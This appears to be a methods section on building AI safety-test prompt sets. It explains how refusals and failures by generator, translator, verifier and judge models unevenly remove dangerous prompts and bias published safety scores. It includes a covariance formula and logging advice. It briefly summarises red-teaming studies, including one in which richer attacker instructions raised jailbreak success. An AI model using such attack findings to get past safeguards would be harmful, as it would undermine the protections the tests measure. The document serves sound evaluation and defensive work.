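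Suppose a cell should contain 50 detailed and 50 general questions about chemical weapons. The target model would respond unsafely to 30% of the detailed questions and 10% of the general ones, so the true failure rate is 20%. The generator refuses 40 of the 100 requests, 35 for detailed questions and 5 for general ones. The builder can refill the cell by sending new requests in the original half-and-half mix or by replacing each refused item with a general question.

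| | Detailed | General | Expected unsafe responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| After the refusals | 15 | 45 | 9 | 15% |
| Refilled with fresh requests | 25 | 75 | 15 | 15% |
| Refilled with general questions | 15 | 85 | 13 | 13% |

Fresh requests don't correct the failure rate because the generator refuses the new detailed requests as often as the old ones. They do lower the standard error from 4.6 to 3.6 percentage points, which makes the wrong figure look more precise. General questions make the failure rate even less accurate. In both cases the table shows 100 of 100.

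As with reweighting, the error can also go upwards. If the two failure rates were swapped, refilling with fresh requests would give 25%.

The best remaining evidence is the number of requests made for each approved prompt. In the example, fresh requests succeed 60% of the time, so the builder needs about 67 of them to get 40 prompts, which brings the total to 167 requests. If the fraud cells needed 100 requests for 100 prompts, the difference would be easy to see. A builder destroys this evidence by deleting failed requests or by giving each retry a new identifier with no link to the original item.

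Refilling also makes empty cells a poor guide to the total loss. A cell with a 90% refusal rate still reaches its quota after about 1,000 requests, so only cells where the generator refuses every request, or where the builder gives up, stay below quota.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) used balanced synthetic prompts in five categories so that differences in sample size wouldn't distort its comparisons. But categories with equal counts can still differ in severity. It helps if a builder publishes where any replacement prompts came from, as Li and colleagues did for the prompts that completed their core set.

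### Published counts of refusals by hazard

Few dataset papers report how many requests a generator refused in each hazard category. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) at least names the refused categories. Its dataset of risky conversations between young people and chatbots is based on a list of 91 specific risks. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, and DeepSeek R1 turned them into dialogues. Yu, Liu and colleagues chose R1 for the dialogues because it completed more of them without refusing, especially on subjects such as grooming and self-harm.

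The synthetic data covers 78 of the 91 risks. Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the 13 gaps. Some risks can't appear in a dialogue at all, such as the presence of child abuse material in a model's training data, so these are structural zeros. For six others, the models consistently refused:

- a chatbot initiating abusive sexual interactions
- a chatbot facilitating simulated child abuse
- a chatbot helping a user to generate child sexual exploitation
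- a chatbot generating hateful or discriminatory speech
- a chatbot helping a user to generate hate speech
- a teenager misusing a chatbot to generate violent content

The paper's list of risks that can't be written as dialogues has seven entries, but one appears twice, so the two lists together name 12 different risks. The paper gives no reason for the thirteenth gap. It also doesn't report how many requests were refused, so readers can't tell how many attempts "consistently" refers to.

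Yu and colleagues chose not to write the refused dialogues by hand, citing ethical constraints, their ethics board's requirements and the difficulty of writing suitable examples. Some of these cells may count as excluded if a law or the board's rules forbade the material. The hate speech and violence cells look more like missing cells, because other datasets contain such text.

The gaps are visible only at the level of the 91 individual risks. Yu and colleagues group these risks into 11 broader categories, each with 43 to 1,316 synthetic snippets, so an auditor who checked only the broader categories would find no empty cells.

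*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports 4,656 candidate safety prompts and a final set of 1,768 (38%), but this rate excludes requests that never produced a candidate. *MultiQ&A* breaks down its filter failures by source dataset (638 came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions) rather than by hazard.

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports block rates by type of harm, although its model was rating videos, not writing prompts. Gemini's safety layer blocked about 1.1% of inputs overall. The rate was about 4.8% for nudity, 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, 0.7% for shocking or graphic content, and zero or almost zero for dangerous challenges, gambling and drugs. These category rates are rough because only 23 of the 64 blocks in the relevant part of the study could be matched to a category. Still, the overall rate hid a rate more than four times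 as high for nudity, and prompt sets could have the same problem.

### Refusals that depend on the target group

Tables of hate prompts often include the targeted group as a factor, and generators respond differently depending on the group. Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 templates for malicious requests, such as a request for an essay on why some group shouldn't hold important jobs, and filled each in turn with 41 groups defined by nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, giving 32,800 prompts. They sent these to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running Gemini once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with the filter set to block only high-risk content.

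In every model, Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest refusal rates, and Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities. Among religions, Jews and Muslims had the highest refusal rates and Taoists the lowest. Transgender women and men had the lowest compliance rates of the five gender groups in every model except GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender.

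Khorramrouz and Levy chart the rates for individual groups, but their counts for a separate analysis of refusal length show how often the group could have made a difference. GPT-4o refused 430 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities, and Llama refused 292. At least one nationality got something other than a full refusal on the remaining 46% of templates for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama. Some of that variation is chance, because each prompt ran only once and the models' outputs are partly random.

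The chi-square statistics help separate the pattern from chance variation, and they can be converted to Cramér's V, which is 0 when the type of response is unrelated to the group and 1 when the group determines it completely. For gender, V is about 0.33 in Llama and 0.04 in GPT-4o. For nationality, V is about 0.23 in Llama and 0.17 in GPT-4o. The group therefore matters, but so does the template, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the generator.

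Combining groups can produce losses that the refusal rates for each group alone don't predict. Khorramrouz and Levy tested 24 combinations on 400 of the templates. When they paired two highly refused groups, as in Mexican transgender men, the refusal rate was usually between the rates for each group alone. But when they paired a transgender identity with a rarely refused nationality or religion, GPT-4o sometimes refused more often than it did for the transgender group alone. An auditor should therefore count refusals in each combined cell rather than estimate them from row and column totals.

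This can happen even when the request isn't malicious. Kashif and colleagues' other set of prompts asked how the models would feel about ordinary situations, such as renting a room to someone. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, while the other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused none. A builder could avoid this loss by choosing a different generator, but would have to count refusals by group to notice it.

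Neither study asked models to write prompts for a safety test, and the models in both are older than the best generators of late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over. A builder who refills every group to the same quota could end up with milder prompts about Mexicans than about the French. A target model could then appear to treat the two groups differently only because the prompts differ.

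### Writers who avoid topics and reviewers who reject prompts

People's choices also remove items, often before anything is logged. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse sets of harmful prompts, 15 of them PhD students. One participant's team, which was building a set about social stigmas, collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. If the published set lists only the stigmas they kept, an excluded stigma, such as one that matters mainly in India, would not appear even as an empty row.

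Another participant filled most of his set with requests for illegal advice because he considered them the most important and straightforward, and thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. That may be a sensible priority, but unless he records it, readers can't tell whether the celebrity category is small because he planned it that way or because he ran out of ideas.

Rejected prompts are easier to trace, provided that the reviewer records a reason. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, an existing benchmark, because their labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. Removing them corrected the set if he was right, but lost 100 valid items from the category if he was wrong. A reason code such as "wrong category" lets a second reviewer check the decision, whereas "low quality" is too vague to check.

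Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge a prompt. One participant said that only a professional could assess the accuracy of an answer about making poison gas, yet none of the 22 participants reported working with experts from outside computer science on these tests. A reviewer without chemistry training might reject a chemist's realistic question as gibberish and approve an amateur's version of it, which would remove the expert persona's most realistic prompts.

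Writers' instructions also affect which prompts get written. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods for finding harmful model behaviour, 38 of them manual. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and those for people often included rules about what not to do. Such rules can exclude every prompt in a cell before anyone starts writing, so an auditor needs the instructions as well as the prompts.

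Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad or very specific harm than when they named one in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions gave examples, and lower when they defined the harm. The attackers were language models, so people might respond differently to the instructions. The findings about examples and definitions also come from only five original texts, which differed in many other ways. Even so, if a builder gives examples for some hazards and not others, the resulting prompts will probably be uneven in strength.

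There is little published evidence on how often people opt out of distressing categories. Yu and colleagues told their annotators that they could pause or withdraw at any time without consequences, and gave them contacts for mental health support, but published no figures on how many did so. A builder can offer the same freedom and still record the number of skipped items in each cell, without names or reasons. If writers skip 30 of 100 items on child abuse and 2 of 100 on fraud, the builder knows which cell lost more items and can avoid giving all the skipped ones to the remaining writers.

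## Prompts lost in translation and automatic checking

A prompt that people have approved can still drop out of the set before testing. If the builder wants the set in several languages, a translator translates each prompt and a verifier checks whether the translation preserves the original request. The verifier is a language model or classifier, so it can refuse to answer, misread a language or misjudge a whole category of prompts.

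### A study that lost its copyright prompts and most of its chemistry prompts

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed counts of such losses in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They tested whether it matters which part of a harmful request is in a foreign language. They split each request into what the user asks for ("Write a script") and the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities"), then put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of every request. The connecting words were always in English.

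One comparison used prompts with only one part in Chinese or Spanish, either the opening request or the harmful content. In both languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 percentage points less often when the harmful content was the translated part. DeepSeek showed the same gap in Spanish and almost none in Chinese. Mistral Small 4 had a gap of 13.7 points in Spanish and 2.6 in Chinese, while GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly everything and had gaps below 2 points. Of these eight differences, only Mistral's Spanish one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

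The results cover 190 of the 300 requests that Zhou and colleagues sampled from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Only HarmBench supplies categories.

| Category | Sampled | After marking the parts | Analysed | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| Chemical and biological | 20 | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 34 | 25 | 20 | 59% |
| General harm | 15 | 13 | 12 | 80% |
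| Cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 | 81% |
| AdvBench (no category) | 69 | 60 | 56 | 81% |
| Other illegal acts | 48 | 42 | 40 | 83% |
| Harassment | 21 | 20 | 20 | 95% |
| **Total** | **300** | **245** | **190** | **63%** |

The first 55 losses came before any translation. Three language models marked where the two parts of each request began and ended, and Zhou and colleagues kept a request only if at least two models agreed on each part. This step removed 17 of the 45 copyright requests (38%), compared with 15% of all other requests. None of the models declined to mark any request, so the losses came from disagreement about wording.

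Google's machine translation service then translated the parts without a failure. Claude Haiku 5.5, the verifier, checked whether each version kept the intent of the original and read as a sentence. Another 55 requests dropped out at this stage, 42 of them from two categories. Chemical and biological requests fell from 17 to 3, and copyright requests fell from 28 to 0. The other categories together lost only 13 of 200.

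The same 300 requests also carried labels from an earlier study, which would have hidden the empty category. Those labels group nearly all the copyright requests with the chemical and general ones under "physical harm". That group shrank from 79 requests to 15, so it looks thin rather than empty.

### Blank verdicts on chemistry and wrong verdicts on copyright

The two categories disappeared for different reasons. The verifier returned 105 empty replies across the 126 versions of the 14 lost chemical and biological requests. For copyright, it returned a verdict on all 252 versions, and 207 of those verdicts were negative.

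Zhou and colleagues never describe the empty replies as refusals, and their appendices don't identify a cause. The pattern suggests a safety mechanism, since 90% of the verifier's 117 empty replies on harmful requests concerned this one group. Poor comprehension of Chinese or Spanish can't explain them, because 15 were replies to the English originals, and ten requests drew an empty reply in all nine versions. But without an error code or block flag, an auditor can't tell whether the model or the provider's filter produced the empty replies. The accurate label for these items is "no verdict", with a note that a safety block is suspected.

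The copyright verdicts are easier to judge because one of the nine versions is the unchanged English original, which must have kept its own intent. The verifier wrongly marked 24 of the 28 copyright originals as having lost their intent. It made no such mistake on the originals in any other category, so the fault lay in how it handled copyright requests and did not depend on translation.

Any builder can run this check with almost no extra work by mixing unchanged original prompts into the verifier's input. Every rejection of an original is a known error, and the error rate by category shows where the verifier is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues' verifier also rated five unchanged English prompts as "not interpretable as a sentence", and they note that no human checked its decisions on intent or naturalness.

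Together, these losses changed what the study measured. Chemical and biological requests made up 6.7% of the sample but 1.6% of the analysed set, and copyright requests fell from 15% to zero. Zhou and colleagues state this limitation and publish the counts behind it.

### When every version has to pass

A request entered the analysis only if all nine of its versions passed. This rule ensures that comparisons between languages use the same requests, but it also makes losses grow quickly. If each version passes independently with probability *p*, a request passes all nine checks with probability *p*⁹, so a pass rate of 95% per version leaves 63% of the requests.

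The rule also magnifies differences between hazards. Suppose 99% of fraud versions and 90% of weapons versions pass. After nine checks, 91% of the fraud requests remain but only 39% of the weapons requests, so the gap has grown from 9 points to more than 50, and adding languages makes it worse.

Real failures tend to cluster, which reduces the effect. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the verifier gave a negative or empty reply to 336 of the 2,205 harmful versions, or 15%. If these failures had been independent, about 55 of the 245 requests would have passed in all nine versions. In fact 190 did, because the verifier tended to fail the same requests repeatedly.

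Even so, the rule accounted for 243 of the 662 prompts that the checks removed from the whole build, which included some harmless requests and whole-sentence translations. It removed those 243 only because another version of the same request had failed. In the copyright category, 45 of the 252 versions received a positive verdict, so judging each version separately could have kept up to 18% of the category's prompts. But no copyright request passed in all nine versions, so the rule left the category empty.

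Requiring only the versions that a particular comparison uses would discard fewer requests. Comparing Spanish with Chinese for one part of the request takes two versions, so a request that failed in a third can still be included. The builder then has to report how many requests each comparison includes, because the groups will differ. Scoring each language on whatever requests survived in it would be riskier, because each language would end up with a different set. The verifier's negative verdicts ranged from 17 in the all-Chinese version to 31 in the all-Spanish one, and Zhou and colleagues' tests show that this spread is unlikely to be chance.

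A strict quality threshold can empty cells in the same way. Zhou and colleagues removed only prompts with the lowest of five naturalness ratings. A minimum rating of 3 would have kept 95% of the prompts in a single-language version but only 44% in one of the mixed-language versions. Mixed-language prompts are supposed to read oddly, so a high threshold would have removed many of them for having the property under study.

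### Translators that refuse

Generators refuse to write some prompts, and language models can also refuse to translate existing ones. The rate of translation refusals varies widely. In a side test by Zhou and colleagues, the older model GPT-4o refused to translate only one of the 300 harmful requests into Chinese.

An earlier paper, *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025), compared systems for translating between Czech, Polish, Slovak, Slovene and English. It used 997 ordinary sentences from Flores-101, a standard translation test, in all 20 directions between the five languages. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of the roughly 20,000 translations (0.55%), and Google's PaLM-2 returned nothing for 23 (0.12%). Kot and colleagues checked all of these cases by hand and found that every one touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, sexual content, killing, drugs or explosives.

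Whether a sentence passed the content filter also depended on the target language. An English sentence about an apartment exploding was translated correctly into Polish, but the request for a Czech translation triggered the filter. The same item can therefore be present in one language's cell and missing from another's. These models date from early 2024 and the sentences weren't harm prompts, so the rates are now mostly of historical interest.

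*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, gives the highest figures. It describes a classifier that decides whether a user's prompt is safe, and the classifier's dataset of 1.26 million prompts. Astroware wrote the prompts in English and had several large language models translate many of them, so the dataset covers 46 languages. The models' refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, with higher rates in languages that have little text online. The dataset is for training rather than safety testing, but a test builder who used the same models in the same way should expect similar losses.

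This isn't visible in the finished dataset. Astroware's seven African languages belong to the group with the higher refusal rates, yet 36% of their released prompts are harmful, the highest share of any translated group. The share in Chinese, Japanese and Korean is 25%. Caps on each language and added harmless prompts affected the final proportions far more than refusals did, so an auditor can't estimate the losses from those proportions.

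Training a model specifically for translation can reduce refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers mostly at Meta, had Llama 3.1 8B translate toxic posts from 17 languages into English. After further training on translation examples, the model refused less often in every language, especially those with plenty of online text. The retrained model improved toxicity detection in only 11 of the 17 languages, mainly the better-resourced ones. A translator that never refuses can still translate less faithfully. Conventional translation systems, like the Google service that Zhou and colleagues used, avoid most refusals.

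### Refusals in a language the detector can't read

A translator that refuses may do so in the target language. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that one of its translators refused in Swahili. The detector searched for English phrases, so it missed the refusal, and the text entered the dataset as a harmless Swahili prompt.

Their replacement detector compares meanings instead of words. It uses a multilingual model to turn each translation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close that list is to the lists for 16 stock refusals in several languages. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them. The developers report this gap from their own data, and a builder using other languages should check it on a sample.

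Automatic detectors can also mark outputs as refusals when they are not. In *Translate, then Detect*, people reviewed a sample of the outputs that a detector had marked as refusals. All of the German and Thai outputs they reviewed were refusals, but only 75% of the Malayalam ones, 70% of the Ukrainian ones and 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were. These percentages are rough, because the samples could be as small as ten per dataset. Still, an auditor who relied on the detector's count for Levantine Arabic might report more than twice as many refusals as there were.

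Some translations fail for reasons unrelated to safety. One provider's model got stuck repeating words in Yoruba, which affected over 27% of its output. Astroware's filter therefore drops any translation of eight or more words in which fewer than 40% of the words are distinct, or in which any pair of words occurs four or more times. Other outputs were just "None" or "N/A", or translated the instructions instead of the prompt. Each of these failures needs its own reason code, because they reflect the translator's ability rather than how dangerous the prompt was.

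### A verifier that can't read Amharic

Verifiers have the same weakness. After translating a harmful prompt, Astroware asked a second language model whether the translation kept the request, its details and its intent. In a pilot with 30 Amharic translations, the verifier rejected 29 that manual review and the refusal detector had found accurate. Given the small sample, the true rate of false rejection is probably between 83% and 99%. A builder who trusted this verifier would have found the Amharic cells almost empty and might have blamed the translator.

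Astroware switched the verifier off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, and relied on the refusal and repetition filters. This kept the prompts in the set, but neither filter can detect a fluent translation that is milder than the original. The sets for these three languages may therefore contain more softened prompts than the others, and a comparison between Yoruba and French would partly measure the difference in checking.

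The two projects also treated missing verdicts differently. Astroware dropped a prompt only after an explicit rejection, so it would have kept a prompt if the verifier returned nothing. Zhou and colleagues dropped prompts without a verdict. Under Astroware's rule, they would have kept any chemical or biological request whose only failures were among the 105 empty replies, but the set would then have included chemistry translations that nobody had checked. A person who reads the language could review the prompts without a verdict. Zhou and colleagues had 117 of these, all short.

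### Telling danger from weak language ability

An auditor who finds almost no Amharic prompts about weapons needs to know whether the translator or verifier rejected the missing prompts as too dangerous or just handles Amharic badly. Reweighting corrects the score only if the losses were unrelated to how dangerous the prompts were. The two causes can overlap, since long technical requests are harder to translate and may also be more dangerous.

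A builder can separate the two by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length and vocabulary and sending both through the same translator and verifier. The figures here are invented, and each group starts with 100 prompts.

| | Harmless twins kept | Harmful prompts kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 88 |
| Amharic | 70 | 40 |

In English, 98 harmless twins and 88 harmful prompts survived, a difference of 10. Only 70 of the harmless twins survived in Amharic, 28 fewer than in English. If the effects of harm and language were independent, about 63 harmful Amharic prompts (70 × 88 ÷ 98) should have survived. Only 40 did, so about 23 more disappeared because they were both harmful and in Amharic. A verifier might produce this pattern if it rejected dangerous-looking prompts whenever it couldn't read them confidently.

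The Amharic pilot lacked this comparison because Astroware verified only harmful translations. Astroware's explanation, that current models can't reliably judge such text, is plausible. The verifier returned explicit negative verdicts rather than refusing to answer. But nobody tested whether it would also have rejected 29 out of 30 accurate translations of harmless questions.

Zhou and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the test. They ran 60 harmless requests through the same nine versions and verifier, and 10 (17%) dropped out, compared with 13 of 200 (7%) harmful requests outside the copyright and chemical categories. Harmfulness in general therefore didn't cause the losses. The comparison is loose because the harmless requests came from a different source and may have been harder to divide into parts, but it suggests the cause is something specific about chemical and biological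 subjects.

### Translations that lose the harm

A translation can also pass every filter but lose the harmful request. Suppose the prompt "How do I open a car without its key?" is translated as "How do I open a car with its key?" The cell still has its full quota, but any sensible response to the new question is safe. If 10 of a cell's 100 prompts changed in this way, at random, a true failure rate of 20% would be measured as 18%.

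Builders often check translations by translating them back into English and comparing the result with the original. Zhou and colleagues scored this comparison by how many characters match in sequence, and their Chinese translations averaged 0.79. The car question and its harmless counterpart would score 0.96, because they differ by only three letters. Zhou and colleagues describe the score as a comparison of text rather than meaning, and didn't use it to reject anything.

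An intent check suits this problem better, provided the verifier is competent in the language. Astroware's check looks for translations that soften the request, hedge the user's intent, remove offensive content or reduce the prompt to a summary. The builder should count these separately from refusals, since they amount to softened substitutes made by the translator, not the generator.

Translation can change a prompt's tone without changing its request. Language models tend to translate slang and abrupt messages into clean, formal sentences. If a table has separate columns for naive and knowledgeable users, formal translation can make the two sound alike, so the cells still contain prompts but the difference between them is lost. Astroware had its translators name the tone of the original, then write a translation in the same tone. Because the named tone stays in the record, a reviewer can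 later check whether the translation matches it.

### Judges that refuse to score

Losses can continue after the prompt set is complete. An automatic judge has to read the harmful prompt along with the target model's response, and it may refuse to score them. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested a small Brazilian Portuguese model on a benchmark with six safety items. The judge refused to score two of them, whatever the response said.

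Menezes and colleagues did not notice these refusals at first because the provider's system returns them as successful replies, with "refusal" given as the stop reason. A program that counts only errors therefore misses them. The missing scores were left out of the average, which covered four items although the team's reports implied six. The team has since corrected eight earlier reports.

Since the refusal didn't depend on the response, every model lost the same two items, and ranking the models on the other four still compares them on equal terms. However, the ranking no longer covers the prompts that the judge treated as most sensitive, and each remaining item counts for a quarter of the average instead of a sixth. The benchmark is tiny and uses one judging set-up, so it shows that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

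The risk is greater when one model does two jobs. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 both as the verifier and as the main judge of responses. If they had kept the chemistry requests by using another verifier, the judge might have returned empty replies on the same subjects, which would only have moved the loss to a later stage.

The target model can also return an empty response. Gemini did so 18 times in Zhou and colleagues' test, including two cases where the provider had blocked the response. Zhou and colleagues treated all 18 as missing. Recording the ones that affected their main comparisons as "did not refuse" would have inflated the differences in those comparisons by 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points.

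### A log of losses at each stage

To trace losses like these, an auditor needs the number of items that entered and left each stage for every cell, and the reason for each loss. Zhou and colleagues published enough counts to reconstruct a short version of this record.

| Stage | Chemical and biological | Copyright | All others | Reason for the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the parts | 20 in, 17 out | 45 in, 28 out | 235 in, 200 out | The annotators disagreed |
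| Translation | 17 in, 17 out | 28 in, 28 out | 200 in, 200 out | No losses |
| Verifier, with all nine versions required | 17 in, 3 out | 28 in, 0 out | 200 in, 187 out | Mostly empty replies for chemistry, negative verdicts for copyright |

The overall retention rate is the product of the rates at each stage. For chemical and biological requests, it is 85% × 100% × 18%, or about 15%, and the log shows that most of the loss happened at the last stage. The overall rate alone could equally have come from a translator that refused requests.

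Behind a summary like this, the builder needs one line for every version of every item at every stage. The line should give the item's permanent identifier, its cell, its language, the name and version of the system that handled it, and the outcome. Useful outcome codes are:

- passed
- refused in words
- blocked by the provider
- empty reply, cause unknown
- unreadable or repetitive text
- rejected, with the verifier's stated reason
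- technical failure
- removed because another version of the same item failed

The last code matters because the items it marks are intact, and a builder can restore them by changing a rule. These items made up more than a third of all removals in Zhou and colleagues' build. The code for unexplained empty replies keeps a builder from recording a guess about the cause as fact.

The number of items going in must also equal the number coming out plus the number lost, with each lost item counted once even if it failed two checks. Zhou and colleagues report 663 reasons for removing 662 prompts, and explain that one prompt had two. Such small discrepancies are harmless when the builder explains them, but an unexplained one may mean that a stage is dropping prompts without recording it.

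Builders should also keep the rejected texts, where the law allows. Astroware stores its rejected and rewritten prompts, and treats a category that keeps failing as a sign that its instructions may be wrong. The log should also cover the target model's responses and the judge's verdicts, because if a cell has 100 prompts but only 60 scored responses, its failure rate is based on those 60.

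## Which way missing prompts push the safety score

A log can show how many prompts each cell lost and at which stage, but not whether the losses made the target model look safer or less safe than it is. The most dangerous prompts usually disappear more often than others, so the losses make the model look safer if it fails on those prompts more often than on the rest. People often assume that it does, but some models handle the most dangerous prompts best, and losing those prompts makes these models look less safe.

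### Why dangerous prompts tend to disappear

Most generators, translators and verifiers are language models whose developers trained them to refuse similar requests. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what models write when their safety training fails, lists 15 harm categories, chosen because they recur across safety standards, AI companies' usage policies and earlier benchmarks. This recurrence gives an idea of how much the policies overlap.

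A prompt on a topic that all these models restrict can fail at every stage, so the losses compound, as they do when a request has to pass in several languages.

Providers' filters and automatic judges reject requests about the same topics. When Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on their 200 prompts, with and without extended reasoning, the provider blocked six requests each time. Their published rates imply that four of the six came from the ten prompts about indiscriminate weapons. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 responses from all 16 models, and it refused to classify 17, at least 12 of which were about weapons. These losses happened after the prompt set was complete, but a builder who used the same models to write or check prompts could face the same restrictions.

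People add to the pattern when they skip distressing topics or avoid prompts that could break the law. The most dangerous prompts can also require expertise that few builders have. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MedHarm, a set of 1,100 high-risk medical questions, for *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. Writing such questions takes knowledge of subjects like toxicology, anaesthesia and drug interactions. They also found that simple prompt generation was not enough, because current models tend to refuse direct harmful requests.

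A safety-trained generator doesn't always refuse weapons topics. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), a paper on adjusting how strongly models express safety instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts under category quotas, and the harmful ones included requests about making weapons. However, each prompt was only 12 to 14 words long, which left little room for the technical detail a chemist might include.

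Human reviewers can also remove the mildest prompts. MedHarm's reviewers wanted a severe test and rejected low-risk questions, as well as implausible, duplicated and overly explicit ones. Of the 1,100 final questions, 901 are rated high or critical risk and only 37 are rated low. Some prompts are removed for reasons that have little to do with danger. For example, Zhou and colleagues' verifier rejected every copyright prompt.

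### A formula for the bias

The direction and size of the bias depend on each cell's design weight *w*, retention rate *r* and failure rate *y*. The design weight is the cell's share of the intended items, so the weights add up to 1. The failure rate is the share of the cell's intended items to which the target model would respond unsafely.

The true score is the weighted average of the failure rates:

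true score = Σ *wy*

The published score includes only the items that survived, so each cell counts in proportion to *w* times *r*:

published score = Σ *wry* ÷ Σ *wr*

This assumes that the survivors in each cell are a fair sample of it. The bottom of the fraction is the overall retention rate, *r̄*. Subtracting the true score from the published one gives

published − true = (Σ *wry* − *r̄* × Σ *wy*) ÷ *r̄*

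The expression in brackets is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which is the weighted covariance of *r* and *y*. So

published − true = cov(*r*, *y*) ÷ *r̄*

If cells with high failure rates tend to lose more of their items, the covariance is negative and the published score is too low. If they tend to lose fewer, the covariance is positive and the score is too high.

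Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer questionnaires. In *Working with Response Probabilities*, Bethlehem (2020) writes the covariance as the correlation between people's chances of responding and their answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The formula is approximate in a survey because each response is partly a matter of chance, but it is exact for a prompt set when *r* is the share of items that actually survived.

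Bethlehem points out that the bias disappears if losses are unrelated to the outcome or if everyone is equally likely to respond, and that a low response rate magnifies a bias but can't create one. So an auditor who knows only that a prompt set kept 77% of its items can't tell whether its safety score is too high or too low.

An equivalent version is easier to use by hand:

published − true = share of items lost × (failure rate of the kept items − failure rate of the lost items)

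*The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of people who didn't take part in the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, uses this comparison. The bias is serious only when many people are missing and they differ greatly from those who answered. Researchers know how many people are missing but not what they would have said. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, likewise note that the covariance is hard to estimate because answers are missing.

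If few items are missing, the bias has to be small. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that automatic checks kept 8,673 of 8,815 generated prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, such as ones that use violent figures of speech. The retention rate was between 98% and 100% for every type. Because the checks removed only 1.6% of the prompts, they could not have changed any overall rate by more than 1.6 percentage points. Harmful prompt sets can lose far more prompts, and the losses can be uneven across types.

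### Both directions in the nine-cell example

The nine-cell example from the start has 700 intended items, of which 540 survive. Suppose builders test two target models on it. Both fail on 10% of the prompts about fraud and age-restricted goods. Model A is prone to unsafe responses about chemical weapons, especially when a chemist asks, while Model B never gives one.

| Cells | Intended | Kept | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
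|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and age-restricted goods (four cells) | 400 | 400 | 10% | 10% |
| Chemical weapons, 15-year-old | 100 | 80 | 5% | 0% |
| Chemical weapons, untrained adult | 100 | 60 | 15% | 0% |
| Chemical weapons, adult chemist | 100 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| **True score** | | | 100 of 700 (14.3%) | 40 of 700 (5.7%) |
| **Published score** | | | 53 of 540 (9.8%) | 40 of 540 (7.4%) |

Model A looks safer than it is. It would have failed on 47 of the 160 lost items, or 29%, compared with 9.8% of the kept ones. The covariance between retention and failure is −0.0345, and dividing it by the retention rate of 0.771 gives a bias of −4.5 percentage points in the measured failure rate.

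Model B looks less safe than it is because it would have handled all 160 missing prompts safely. Its covariance is +0.0131, which gives a bias of +1.7 points. Both models have the same prompt set and the same missing prompts.

The missing prompts also distort the comparison between the two models. Model A's true failure rate is 2.5 times Model B's, but the ratio in the published scores is 1.3. A benchmark that grades systems against a reference model would therefore understate how much worse Model A is.

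For Model A, the direction depends on its failure rate in the chemist's cell. With the other failure rates as in the table, the published score is correct if that rate is 8.7%, too low if it is higher, and too high if it is lower. No prompt from that cell survived, so the prompt set contains no direct evidence of the rate. Reweighting the six surviving cells raises Model A's score only from 9.8% to 10%.

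Uneven losses within a cell can add to the bias. If the generator refused to write the untrained adult's more dangerous prompts, so that 6 of the 60 remaining prompts get an unsafe response instead of 9, Model A's published score falls to 50 of 540, or 9.3%. The formula also covers this case if *r* and *y* describe individual prompts instead of cells.

### Evidence that losses can make models look less safe

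Real models often resemble Model B. Across the 16 models Li and colleagues tested, about 95% of the classified responses to requests about violent crimes did not comply, compared with 92% for sex-related crimes and 47% for specialised advice. The models were thus most reliable on some of the topics that a generator is most likely to refuse.

Suppose a set has 100 prompts about violent crimes and 100 asking for specialised advice. The target model complies on average with 5 of the first hundred and 53 of the second, or 29% overall. If the generator refuses to write half of the violent crime prompts, chosen at random, about 55 or 56 cases of compliance remain among 150 prompts, and the rate rises to 37% although the model hasn't changed.

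This overstates the likely effect on a failure rate, because Li and colleagues measured whether a response did what the user asked, not whether it was dangerous. A model can comply with a request for medical or legal advice and give a sensible answer.

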